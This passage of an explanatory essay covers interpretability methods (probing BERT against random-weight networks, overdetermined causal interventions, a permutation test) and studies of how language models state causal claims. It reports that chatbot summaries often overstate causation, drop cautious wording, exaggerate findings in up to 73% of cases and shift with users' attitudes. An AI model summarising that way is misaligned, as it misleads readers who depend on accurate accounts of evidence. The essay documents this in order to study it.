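*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that even technical methods for explaining networks often produce such results. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. The equivalent for AI is to analyse a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and still find an explanation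 of how it does its task.

The paper tests probing, a common method in which researchers train a simple classifier to predict some property from a network's internal signals. The network was BERT, an older language model, and the property was whether a film review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing. But when the experimenters compared it with 100 copies of BERT with random weights, they could not statistically distinguish any of its layers from the random ones, although the later layers showed an upward trend. For grammatical categories, only the middle layers of the trained network beat the random copies.

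Random networks do this well because much of the information is already in the words. A review that contains "terrible" still differs from one that contains "wonderful" after a random network has transformed both, and a probe can learn the difference. Successful probing is therefore poor evidence that BERT learned to compute sentiment during training, although the result does not show that BERT ignores sentiment.

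Interventions on a network can produce misleading explanations, even though they avoid the confounders that affect correlational methods such as probing. The experimenter can change any internal signal and rerun the software. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which causal methods produced explanations for random networks, or several incompatible explanations for one network. It attributes much of this to overdetermination, where several pathways inside a network are each enough to produce the same output.

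Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces every output and concludes that the network works through A. Another researcher switches off A and concludes that it works through B. Each explanation fits its experiment perfectly, and neither is simpler than the other. A third researcher who switched off one unit at a time and looked for changes in the output would find none, and might conclude that neither unit matters.

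More varied interventions show which explanation is correct here. When the input is 0, setting either A or B to 1 changes the output to 1. Only the explanation with both pathways predicts both results. The paper works through a similar case and also concludes that richer interventions can separate explanations that simpler ones cannot. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will be enough.

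*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits, state their uncertainty, and compare each finding with the same analysis of randomised networks. For the comparison, they count how many random networks score at least as well as the real one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test takes little compute, but passing it shows only that a finding is specific to the trained network. Both incomplete explanations in the example with A and B could pass.

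### What readers believe when AI uses causal words

Most people will meet causal claims from AI in ordinary sentences. A chatbot that answers "this diet reduces anxiety" has made a causal claim, even if it did no causal inference, and its source may have made the same claim without good evidence. In 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania examined 194,631 social science articles based on cross-sectional data, which are collected at a single time without an experiment. The Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* (2026) reports that 46% used causal language. The University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* reports that the share rose from about 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024.

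The researchers used language models to classify the articles, so the figures depend on how well the models recognise causal wording. An effect may also be real even if the article's data cannot show it. But the finding complicates the argument that language models can learn about interventions from text, because a sentence such as "social media use increases anxiety" does not show whether the claim came from an experiment or a survey.

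When asked to simplify an article or explain its practical implications, language models frequently made correlational findings sound more causal. They also dropped cautious wording, and their summaries could shift with the user's attitudes. Some prompts, however, produced summaries with fewer causal overstatements than the original abstracts. The overstatement is therefore avoidable, but users have to know to ask for a more careful summary.

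Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes a similar result from Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee. They collected almost 5,000 summaries of scientific work from ten language models and found inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases. The study covered exaggeration in general, so 73% is not a rate of causal errors.

In the Pennsylvania experiments, people were more likely to believe a finding was causal when the abstract used causal phrases. The effect was weaker when the abstract clearly labelled the study's design and used only the language of association. A chatbot that wrote "in a survey, with no experiment" next to a claim might help its users in the same way, without any change to the network.

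Fluent causal output can also mislead researchers, some of whom now use language models to simulate how a population would respond to a policy. In *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, Li and Ji (2026) ask whether the models can infer the effects of such interventions. A simulator that reproduced the hospital's recovery rates of 58% and 72% exactly would look right but still give the wrong effect for the drug.

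The Pennsylvania experiments measured what people believed, and a causal explanation could strengthen belief without improving decisions. Average accuracy may not reveal the difference. Suppose an AI system answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and users accept 70% of its answers, whether right or wrong, and choose the opposite for the rest. They are right 62% of the time. If an explanation leads them to accept 90% of both right and wrong answers, their accuracy rises to 74%, although they are no better at telling good answers from bad. In a new hospital where the system is right only 40% of the time, the same increase in acceptance would lower their accuracy from 46% to 42%.

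An experiment on explanations therefore has to include cases where the AI is wrong, and measure how often users reject its advice then. The asthma rule would be a good test case, because a doctor who saw only a low risk score might send the patient home. Seeing that asthma had lowered the score would give the doctor a reason to overrule it.
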